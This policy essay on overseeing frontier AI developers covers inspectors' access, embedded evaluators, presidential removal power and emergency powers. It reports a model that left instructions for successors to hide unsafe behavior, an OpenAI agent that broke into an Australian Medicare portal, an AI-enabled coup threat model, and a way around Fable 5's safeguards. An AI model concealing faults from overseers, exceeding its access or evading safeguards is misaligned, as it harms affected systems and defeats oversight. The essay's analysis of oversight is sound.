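The department had narrowed the Board's access with an internal order, and the Board waited about 19 months for an act of Congress to restore it. In December 2019, Congress settled the dispute by changing the statute's wording to "prompt and unfettered access" and making clear that the Board's work covers worker safety. The department revised its order in 2020 and signed an access agreement with the Board in February 2022.

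The Board has since lost its quorum as well. When its chair, Joyce Connery, left in January 2025, it had only two of its five seats filled, one short of a quorum. Thomas Summers, one of the two remaining members, had a term that ran only until that October. The Board's staff can keep visiting sites without a quorum, but the members can't vote on a formal recommendation.

### What an inspector of AI would need to see

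Most of the evidence at an AI company is on servers, so an inspector would need access to the right systems more than access to the building. Training logs are a good place to start, because they record which behavior developers rewarded and how the model changed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found its GPT-5.6 Sol model had begun, during training, to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. An inspector who tested only the finished model might never learn this.

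The inspector would also need to know which unreleased models employees use and what those models can access. Safety tests cannot replace this knowledge. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. The inspector should still see all the tests, including unpublished ones, and be able to repeat them.

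Incident records should include near misses and the date on which anyone first noticed a problem. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and alleged 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An inspector with the underlying records could check that count and decide which incidents were serious. With records of compute use, the inspector could also check whether a company's data centers did much more work than its declared training runs and services explain, and ask about the rest, much as nuclear inspectors account for missing material.

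After the Hugging Face breach, two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood investigated at OpenAI, at first for two days and eventually for six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. To review this much material, a commission would need a larger permanent staff and its own tools for searching the records.

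A commission could also require the company to tell inspectors where to look. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes three triggers for reports inside a government AI project: a regular date, such as the end of each quarter; a set increase in effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms; and any capability on a fixed list appearing. She would set the reporting thresholds well below the level at which work must stop, so that leaders have time to react. She would also give staff a dissent channel, where concerns must be resolved as well as recorded, and a surrogate to speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. A commission could impose the same duties on private developers and have its inspectors check the reports against the logs.

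### The embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". This sounds like the NRC's rule for resident inspectors, but each company decides what "employee-like access" means and whom to admit.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators would watch models during training, follow decisions and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*,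 Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that an independent evaluator should not belong to an AI company, take payment that depends on its findings, or have other significant business with the companies it assesses. Accenture seems to fail the last test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators. Anthropic was discussing a role for METR, which would use its own money. METR says it takes no funding from AI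 companies or their executives, but David Sacks and other critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

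The assessors can see a lot, including some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But OpenAI approves the members of some of the teams, and Apollo can freely interview only employees the company has cleared in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no industry standard exists yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

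OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavorable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo includes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group insisted on a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right lets readers distinguish a team that found nothing from one that couldn't look. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's principles for assessors also call for time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for an exploitable security hole, but much less for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

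Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. He seems right on both points. The assessors may well discover things that a distant regulator would miss, but they work for weeks or months on terms the company has agreed to, whereas an NRC resident inspector can walk into the control room at night without asking anyone.

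The right to question staff also depends on whether staff feel free to answer. In October OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this, saying that the three had violated its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information and that it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Either account could be true, and an employer needs some rules about confidential material. A statute could remove much of the uncertainty by protecting any disclosure by any employee to a cleared inspector.

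### The Medicare portal

In 2026, Australia's government had to depend on OpenAI's own report of a breach. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance program. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts tabled in parliament.

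OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government objected mainly to the delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs, but the company did not notify the government until September 10, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

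OpenAI could probably have warned officials in August and continued its investigation alongside them. A company needs some time to check a report before alarming a foreign government, but Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, used OpenAI's description to confirm the vulnerability the day after it began its own validation.

The Australian side lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Another week passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a dedicated emergency channel for AI dangers, modeled on an American system for urgent intelligence that began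 in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

An inspector at OpenAI would probably not have caught the agent in June, when the company itself had not noticed it. The inspector could have helped in August by seeing the new entry in the incident records and calling Canberra. A legal deadline for reporting to a named official might have achieved much of this for less money. But such a deadline normally starts when the company learns of the incident, and OpenAI supplied the August date for that. To check whether anyone there knew earlier, an official would need the right to read the logs and question the people who wrote them.

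### Trade secrets and classified work

Developers have good reason to keep some of this material secret. A rival could save months of work by learning how a company trains its models, and stolen weights would be worth even more. Inspectors might leak such information or take it to their next job.

American law already deals with part of this risk. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authorization. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses secret data after promising to protect them. These rules limit what officials can reveal without restricting what they can read. A commission could also require inspectors to examine the most sensitive files on the company's premises without copying them, and bar inspectors from joining a competitor for a year or two. OpenAI's *Our first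 phase of embedded assessments* already provides for a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods.

Publication needs a separate rule. When Anthropic let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations with its models, it kept the right to review their work only for users' privacy, information that could help people misuse a model, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could publish results that embarrassed the company. The same limits would suit an inspector's report, but a company could still remove a great deal if it alone decided what counted as confidential. The commission should make the final decision on disputed passages, after giving the company a few days to object or go to court.

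Classified work is harder to inspect because the executive controls security clearances. Even the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's statute lets the energy secretary deny information to anyone who lacks the right clearance or doesn't need the information for their duties. An AI statute could require the government to grant clearances to a group of inspectors before any dispute arises. The inspectors could then send a full report to the relevant committees of Congress and publish a summary without the classified details. If the statute also required written reasons for any refusal of access, a department could not quietly narrow inspections through an internal order.

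Inspectors also don't need to know everything about a secret operation. They could test a model and check the security of its weights before a military agency takes delivery, without learning which targets or networks the agency has in mind. But they would then know little about how the model behaves in use, which is when the Medicare breach happened. The agency would at least have to keep incident records that cleared inspectors could read later, with operational details removed.

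## Independence: removal, budgets and review of rules

Commissioners who can refuse a company a license, or send inspectors into its offices, will sometimes use those powers in ways the president dislikes. From 1935 until June 2026, Congress could protect them by allowing dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court has struck down that protection at one major commission, with reasoning that applies to most of the others. A statute for an AI commission could still set fixed terms and limit each party's seats, but the president could probably dismiss any member at any time.

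### The rule of 1935

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative Republican who was two years into a seven-year term on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By law Roosevelt needed a reason such as inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he gave none. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

Roosevelt had good reason to expect to win. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court had held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote broadly about the president's control over everyone who carries out the laws. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They reasoned that a postmaster was a purely executive official, whereas the FTC helped Congress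 by filling in the details of a general law and helped the courts by hearing cases. Congress could therefore protect commissioners who did this "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work from being fired at will.

Congress then created dozens of agencies on this model, including the NRC. The Court began to narrow the rule in 2010. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it held that Congress could not protect the single director of a consumer-finance agency from dismissal, but it left that protection in place for members of multi-member commissions. For the next few years, anyone designing an AI regulator had a legal reason to prefer five commissioners to one director.

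### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter, whom Trump had first nominated in 2018, sued, and a district judge ordered the government to let her work. An appeals court refused to suspend that order because *Humphrey's Executor* had settled the question. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and took the case early. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*, with Chief Justice John Roberts writing the majority opinion.

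Roberts started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. He argued that the framers deliberately chose a single executive. Most states at the time had governors who could act only with a council's consent, and the framers wanted one person whom voters could blame. The president needs officers because one person can't execute every law, but in Roberts's account they use the president's power and have none of their own. If he could not dismiss them, they could use that power against his wishes, and voters would no longer know whom to hold responsible.

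Roberts relied most on evidence from the First Congress, whose members debated in 1789 who could remove the heads of the first departments. James Madison argued that removal belonged to the executive power, which Congress had "no right to diminish or modify". Congress then passed laws that assumed the president already had the power to remove these officials. Roberts treated this as settling what the Constitution meant, and he read *Myers* as confirming it.

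Roberts argued that the 1935 ruling in *Humphrey's Executor* depended on the claim that the FTC exercised no executive power at all, and that later cases had rejected this claim. Today the FTC writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies, decides cases against them in its own proceedings and sues them in federal court. Roberts concluded that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, so the president must be able to remove its leaders at will. An AI commission that licensed developers would fall under this rule.

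Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, disputed nearly every step. In her reading, the House in 1789 decided only that a president could remove officials when Congress was silent on removal, and never considered whether Congress could set limits. Roberts replied that the two questions are the same, because Congress can't limit a power the Constitution gives the president, any more than it can limit pardons. Sotomayor also noted that *Myers* concerned a law requiring the Senate's consent to a removal, so the Court didn't need to rule in that case on laws that only require a reason for removal.

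The dissenters also made a practical argument. Presidents could already choose the FTC's chair, influence its budget and dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. If they can also dismiss members over policy, they can get around a party limit by firing everyone from the other party, cut short any fixed term, and even reduce a commission to its chair. This prediction seems sound whichever side is right about 1789. At the FTC, only Republicans were left. The appointment timetable worked out earlier for a five-seat AI commission also depends on members being able to finish their terms.

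### What the ruling leaves open

The Court ruled only on the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises members of Congress, concluded in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that Congress probably can no longer give for-cause removal protection to members of any commission that exercises executive power. Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to be affected.

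In earlier cases of this kind, the Court struck out the removal clause and left the rest of the statute in force. If it did the same to an AI statute, the commission would lose its independence but keep its licensing powers, and some of its supporters in Congress might not have voted for that. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, raised the same worry about existing agencies, saying that Congress may have given them so much power only because it thought presidents couldn't control them, and that a president could veto any attempt to take it back. Congress could write a fallback into the original AI statute. For example, if a court struck down the commissioners' protection from removal, the commission might need a judge's approval before suspending a model.

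Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work, and he cited an earlier case that distinguished gathering information from suing people. The members of an AI body that investigated and reported to Congress might therefore keep their protection from removal, as long as the body couldn't grant licenses or punish anyone. Compulsory inspection would be harder to classify, because it uses the government's power against a private company.

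The position of officials below the commissioners is less certain. Lawfare argued that the ruling is best read as covering only the most senior officers, but acknowledged that Roberts wrote nothing to exclude the others. An essay in The Regulatory Review, *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026), suggested that Congress may still be able to protect administrative law judges, who hear cases inside agencies, because their superiors now answer to the president. If so, a judge hearing a developer's appeal could be harder to remove than the commissioners who refused the license.

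### Why the Federal Reserve came out differently

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four against Trump and let Lisa Cook stay in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while her lawsuit continues. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three *Slaughter* dissenters to form the majority. Trump had told Cook in August 2025 that he was removing her over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. CRS describes the ruling in *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

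The government claimed that Trump had a valid cause and that courts could not review his judgment. It had not argued that Cook's protection was unconstitutional. The majority held that courts could review the judgment and that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing. It did not fully define "cause", but said that a court should consider how serious the alleged misconduct was and how closely it related to a governor's duties.

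The majority then ruled on the constitutional question anyway, because silence might have made people doubt the central bank's status. The First Congress had set up a national bank that the government partly owned but whose directors answered only to its private shareholders. A second national bank had similar independence. The majority took these banks as evidence that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy, and saw the Federal Reserve as continuing their tradition. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined Roberts in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and saw "serious tension" between the decisions. Sotomayor, who was in the majority in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the founders' reasoning should protect only agencies that influence monetary policy.

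CRS infers that the Court may look for similar models from the founding era when it considers other officials. Lawyers for an AI commission would struggle to find one. Perhaps the closest early example in safety regulation is the steamboat law of 1838, under which federal district judges appointed inspectors of hulls and boilers. But Congress passed it almost 50 years after the 1789 debate, and a local boiler inspector has little in common with a commissioner who sets national policy.

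The lawyers might do better to argue from the reasons for independence. Investors would lose confidence in a central bank that cut interest rates to help a president win an election, and the public could lose confidence in a safety verdict that a president could order. This is a respectable argument for Congress to consider, but as a legal test it would also cover regulators of nuclear power, medicines and much else, and the *Slaughter* majority rejected Slaughter's proposal that courts ask only whether Congress had acted reasonably. Copying the Federal Reserve's 14-year terms or its funding would not give an AI commission the history it lacks. Congress should probably assume that such a commission would not qualify for the exception.

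### Control without dismissal

Presidents can direct a commission in several ways without removing anyone, as the NRC's experience since 2025 shows. On February 18, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which required independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publishing them. The office had reviewed other agencies' major rules since 1981, and its officials can ask for changes or send a draft back. Trump exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. He gave the White House budget office more say over how independent agencies spend their money, and barred their staff from adopting legal interpretations that contradict his own or the attorney general's.

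These powers could matter more to an AI commission than the threat of dismissal. Suppose the commissioners wanted to require a license for any model above a certain threshold of biological capability. They would probably set that threshold in a rule, so the White House could hold up the draft until they raised the threshold. White House review doesn't normally cover decisions on individual licenses, but the attorney general could still tell the commission's lawyers what counts as a "release", and so which models need a license.

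The administration defends the February order with the argument Roberts made, that officials who issue binding rules should answer to someone the voters elected. Central review can also stop two agencies from giving a company contradictory instructions. But much of the bargaining over a draft happens in private. If the White House persuades a commission to weaken a rule and the commission publishes it as its own, voters may blame the wrong people, which is the confusion Roberts wanted to avoid.

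On May 23 Trump issued a separate order to remake the NRC. Besides setting the 18-month limit on reactor licensing, he told the commission to revise all its regulations, with drafts due in nine months and final rules in 18. It also had to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk, and reorganize its staff in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. Trump wanted to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, and argued that the NRC had guarded against unlikely dangers without considering the harm of having less nuclear power. Many Democrats shared part of this complaint. In 2024 Congress had passed the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to work more efficiently.

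Three weeks later, the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in a short email that gave no reason. Hanson said his dismissal was contrary to law and long-standing precedent. A White House spokeswoman replied that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", and that the president may remove people who exercise his executive authority. A year later, the Supreme Court took much the same view of that authority in *Slaughter*.

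The results at the NRC so far are mixed and hard to attribute. According to press reports in late summer 2025, nearly 200 of roughly 2,800 staff had left since January, though some had taken a resignation offer made to most federal workers. The commission had only three members for almost all of the period from July to early December, so one more departure would have left it without a quorum. In September, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that he could be dismissed any day. This kind of pressure is hard to detect in voting records, because a yes vote cast under pressure is recorded like any other.

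Reviews have become faster, but the May order can't be the only cause. NRC staff finished TerraPower's safety review in 21 months, well ahead of the original schedule, and 14 of those months had passed before Trump signed the order. The order may have sped up the last third of the review, but Congress had already been pressing the agency to move faster.

Commission staff are also easier to replace than they used to be. Gorsuch pointed to a 2026 rule that placed tens of thousands more federal positions, including some in independent agencies, in a category with weaker protection against dismissal. If an AI commission's chief scientist held such a post, a president could change the advice commissioners received by replacing the scientist, without removing any commissioners.

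A president can also control an agency through its funding. The NRC collects most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, but Congress must still approve its spending every year. Congress could let an AI commission keep its fees automatically, and in 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. Permanent funding can protect an agency from Congress, but it offers much less protection from a president who chooses the person who requests the money. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that he would not request the next payment.

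### When too few members remain to vote

A president who can remove commissioners at will can stop a commission from acting. *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026), another Regulatory Review essay, observed that a president can paralyze an agency by firing leaders who refuse to resign. For a licensing commission, the consequences depend on the default rule, which determines what happens when the commission does not act.

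If the president dismisses three members of a five-seat commission with a quorum of three, the remaining two can read reports and question staff, but they can't vote on applications. If the law forbids release without a license, every developer with a finished model has to wait until the Senate confirms at least one new commissioner. If the law instead lets developers release any model the commission doesn't block, they can release even those that the staff consider dangerous.

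Presidents could misuse either rule. If developers could release models by default, a president who wanted faster releases would only need to empty the seats. With a license requirement, the same president would have to find commissioners willing to approve releases and get them through the Senate. But a president who wanted to harm one developer could then dismiss a majority just before the commission approved that company's model, although this would delay its competitors as well. On balance, the license rule looks safer because it gives developers a reason to lobby for a full commission, whereas they might benefit from an empty one if they could release models by default.

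The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum while the programs it oversees continued. Congress created the five-seat board after the September 11 attacks to check whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy and civil liberties. In January 2025 it had three Democrats, one Republican and an empty seat. The White House asked the Democrats to resign and then dismissed them, leaving Beth Williams as the only member, two short of a quorum. She and the staff could continue some existing work, but the board could not open new reviews or vote on reports. The intelligence agencies did not need the board's permission to run their programs, so they could continue with less outside scrutiny.

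Two of the dismissed members sued. The board's statute didn't mention removal, but in May 2025 a district judge found that Congress had meant to protect members from it. The appeals court overturned that ruling. Even a quick victory would have been only a partial remedy, because the board would still have missed the chance to review in advance the decisions agencies made while the members were gone.

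In January 2025, Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, one of the three members of the National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and workers. This left the board without a quorum, and appeals that needed its vote were stuck until the Senate confirmed new members in December. A worker appealing over an unfair dismissal had to wait, much as a developer would under a "no license, no release" rule if the commission lost its quorum.

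Congress can still write quorum and voting rules after *Slaughter*. CRS suggests requiring a supermajority, so that the president's party, which normally has a bare majority of seats, would need at least one vote from outside the party. The president could fire a member who withheld that vote, but would still lack it until the Senate confirmed a replacement. CRS warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act.

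A supermajority requirement also has opposite effects under the two default rules. Under "no license, no release", requiring four of five votes gives any two members the veto that Hastings-Woodhouse wants. If four votes are needed to block a release, however, two members can let a dangerous model through. Congress could reduce the disruption when the commission lacks a quorum by authorizing staff in advance to approve low-risk models until it can vote again.

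### Whether to insulate an AI regulator

Supporters of presidential control would also apply the argument from elections to AI licensing, because commissioners would have to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for new medicines or a lead over China. Independence from the president also doesn't free an agency from politics. Roberts cited an article Kagan wrote before she became a judge, which argued that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it. An independent AI commission might spend its time pleasing a few committee chairs, or the developers who supply most of its information.

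These are good reasons to let an elected president set broad policy, but much weaker reasons to let him decide an individual company's case. Gorsuch warns in his *Slaughter* concurrence that a president can now combine the powers of agencies that used to act separately. A business that escapes an investigation by one agency might then face a hostile rule from a second or a prosecution by a third. Frontier developers would be especially exposed because they also want government contracts and permission to export. If the president also controlled a licensing commission, he could threaten a company's next model over a dispute unrelated to safety.

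Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader who wants to seize power illegally would need far fewer willing people if AI systems could do enough of the work of soldiers and officials. Without such systems, the leader needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders.

They describe several ways this could happen. The head of a government or company might openly make AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone might hide a loyalty in a model, which could pass it on to successors it helped build. Or a small group might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy. Their proposed safeguards include rules against using AI for a coup, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and shared access so that no group has the most powerful systems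 to itself.

If the president could benefit from such access, an auditor he can fire is a poor safeguard against it, because he could dismiss the auditor as soon as the audit found something. This concern doesn't depend on distrust of any particular president, since a statute also has to work under later ones.

The scenario depends on AI systems that could replace large parts of an army or civil service, and nobody has shown when or whether these will exist. Davidson and his co-authors worry about company executives as well as heads of state, and a president with real authority over developers may be the best protection against those executives. An insulated commission could itself become a danger if it held model weights or could tell developers what to train. Their argument therefore supports protecting the people who audit powerful AI systems, especially systems the government uses, but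 it gives little reason to deny the president control over a commission that decides whether a company may sell a new chatbot.

Congress could assign licensing to commissioners whom the president can dismiss, and inspection to officials with stronger protection against removal. The inspectors would examine how companies and government departments use their models, and report to Congress. *Slaughter* leaves some room for this if the inspectors cannot punish or forbid, but courts would still have to decide how far their right of entry extends.

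A more modest protection would require the president to give Congress advance notice and written reasons before dismissing a commissioner or inspector. Federal law already requires 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for dismissing inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside departments. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving that notice. A judge ruled in September that this was unlawful but declined to reinstate them, partly because Trump could then have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. Still, 30 days might give an AI inspector in the middle of an investigation enough time to finish a report and send it to Congress.

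## Emergency powers: who may suspend the ordinary rules

A president may be able to stop a company's model without first dismissing any commissioners, because other statutes can let officials act on their own, sometimes within hours. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law this way against two Anthropic models, and customers everywhere lost access to both.

A statute can widen a commission's powers, transfer them to its chair, or let the executive act without the commission. All three arrangements are loosely called "emergency power", but they differ in who decides that there is an emergency and who can object afterwards.

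### Wider powers for the commission

Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the commission suspend any license when Congress has declared a state of war or national emergency, if the commission judges this necessary to "the common defense and security". The commission may also order the recapture of plutonium or enriched uranium from licensees, enter a plant to get it, or order a reactor to operate. The government must pay just compensation for damage from recapturing material or operating a plant.

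The clause lets the commission decide how to respond to an emergency, but only after Congress decides that one exists. The president cannot use it alone, which makes abuse difficult but also makes the clause hard to invoke. Congress has not declared war since 1942, and presidents now declare national emergencies themselves under a 1976 statute. The NRC, which inherited the power, appears never to have used it.

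The NRC has had little need for section 108 because its ordinary powers are fast. On March 31, 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down immediately after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. A plant's owner can contest such an order but normally has to obey it in the meantime. An AI commission with the same ordinary power to suspend a license would rarely need an emergency clause. Congress could keep the clause for drastic steps such as seizing model weights, but recapture would work less well for weights than for uranium, because inspectors can weigh the uranium left at a plant but can't be sure that nobody kept a copy of a file.

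### One commissioner acting for five

During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to manage the emergency as a group, far from the plant and with poor information. Their chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and Pennsylvania's governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". A presidential inquiry recommended replacing the commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more authority under a reorganization plan that took effect in October 1980.

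Section 3 of the plan gives the chairman all the commission's functions in "an emergency concerning a particular facility or materials licensed or regulated" by the NRC. The chairman can declare the emergency, issue orders and advise the public, and can delegate these tasks to another commissioner or to staff. He must follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep his colleagues informed as far as conditions allow, and give them a full report afterwards. The other commissioners do not vote on whether an emergency exists, and the plan sets no end date for the chairman's authority.

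Gregory Jaczko was chairman of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on March 11, 2011. Five days later the NRC advised Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave, although Japan had evacuated people only within about 12 miles. On the same day Jaczko told Congress that a spent fuel pool at the plant had no water left, which later proved wrong. Republicans in Congress objected that he had used emergency authority without formally declaring an emergency, and that the NRC did not license the Japanese reactor. Jaczko maintained that he had acted within his powers.

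In June 2011, the NRC's inspector general reported that Jaczko had stayed within his authority in a dispute over a nuclear waste site but had not been forthcoming with the other commissioners. A second report, in June 2012, examined complaints that Jaczko had broken the 1980 plan, including after Fukushima. It described more than 15 occasions on which his behavior toward commissioners or senior staff had not supported open discussion. Jaczko had announced his resignation the month before.

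The plan's wording made some of this trouble likely. In normal times the chairman is already the agency's spokesman and head of its staff, so his colleagues may not be able to tell when he has begun to use emergency authority. Congress later used the NRC's spending law to require the chairman to notify the other commissioners and the appropriations committees within a day of starting to use that authority, and to explain why. He must then report to them every week until he stops, but they still get no vote on its use.

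A chair with such powers would be useful in an AI emergency, when a few hours may matter. But if Congress also let the president replace the chair at any time, as at the NRC, a president could name a chair willing to suspend a model and have it suspended the same day. The other four commissioners would be entitled only to an explanation.

### Acting without the commission

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memorandum, cites a count in which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976. To use the Act, the president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The Act exempts "informational materials", and it is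 unclear whether courts would treat model weights as such.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency declared to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lasts a year, and the president can renew it. Congress can pass a resolution to end it sooner, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border under the 1976 act, and he vetoed the resolution.

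The memorandum also covers an older power under the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close or take over certain electronic devices in a declared emergency. These might include the computers in a data center. No president has used this power, and courts could well refuse to apply the Act's wording about navigational aids to AI.

Export controls don't require a declared emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology need a license to be exported, and it keeps a list of more than 3,000 items. It can also require a license for an unlisted item that might help a foreign army's intelligence service or a weapons program.

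The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can quickly restrict a company's exports by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. BIS does this when its officials find an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a forbidden user or use. Once the letter arrives, the company needs a license for the exports described in the letter and can face criminal and civil penalties for exporting without one. BIS publishes no draft and takes no public comments. In August 2022, for example, it sent the chip designer Nvidia a letter that immediately restricted sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

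Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually concern particular foreign customers and often come before a public rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but BIS does not need their agreement to send a letter. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue in court that officials exceeded their statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but will find it harder to argue that they weighed the evidence badly.

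### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer networks. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

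Within days the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

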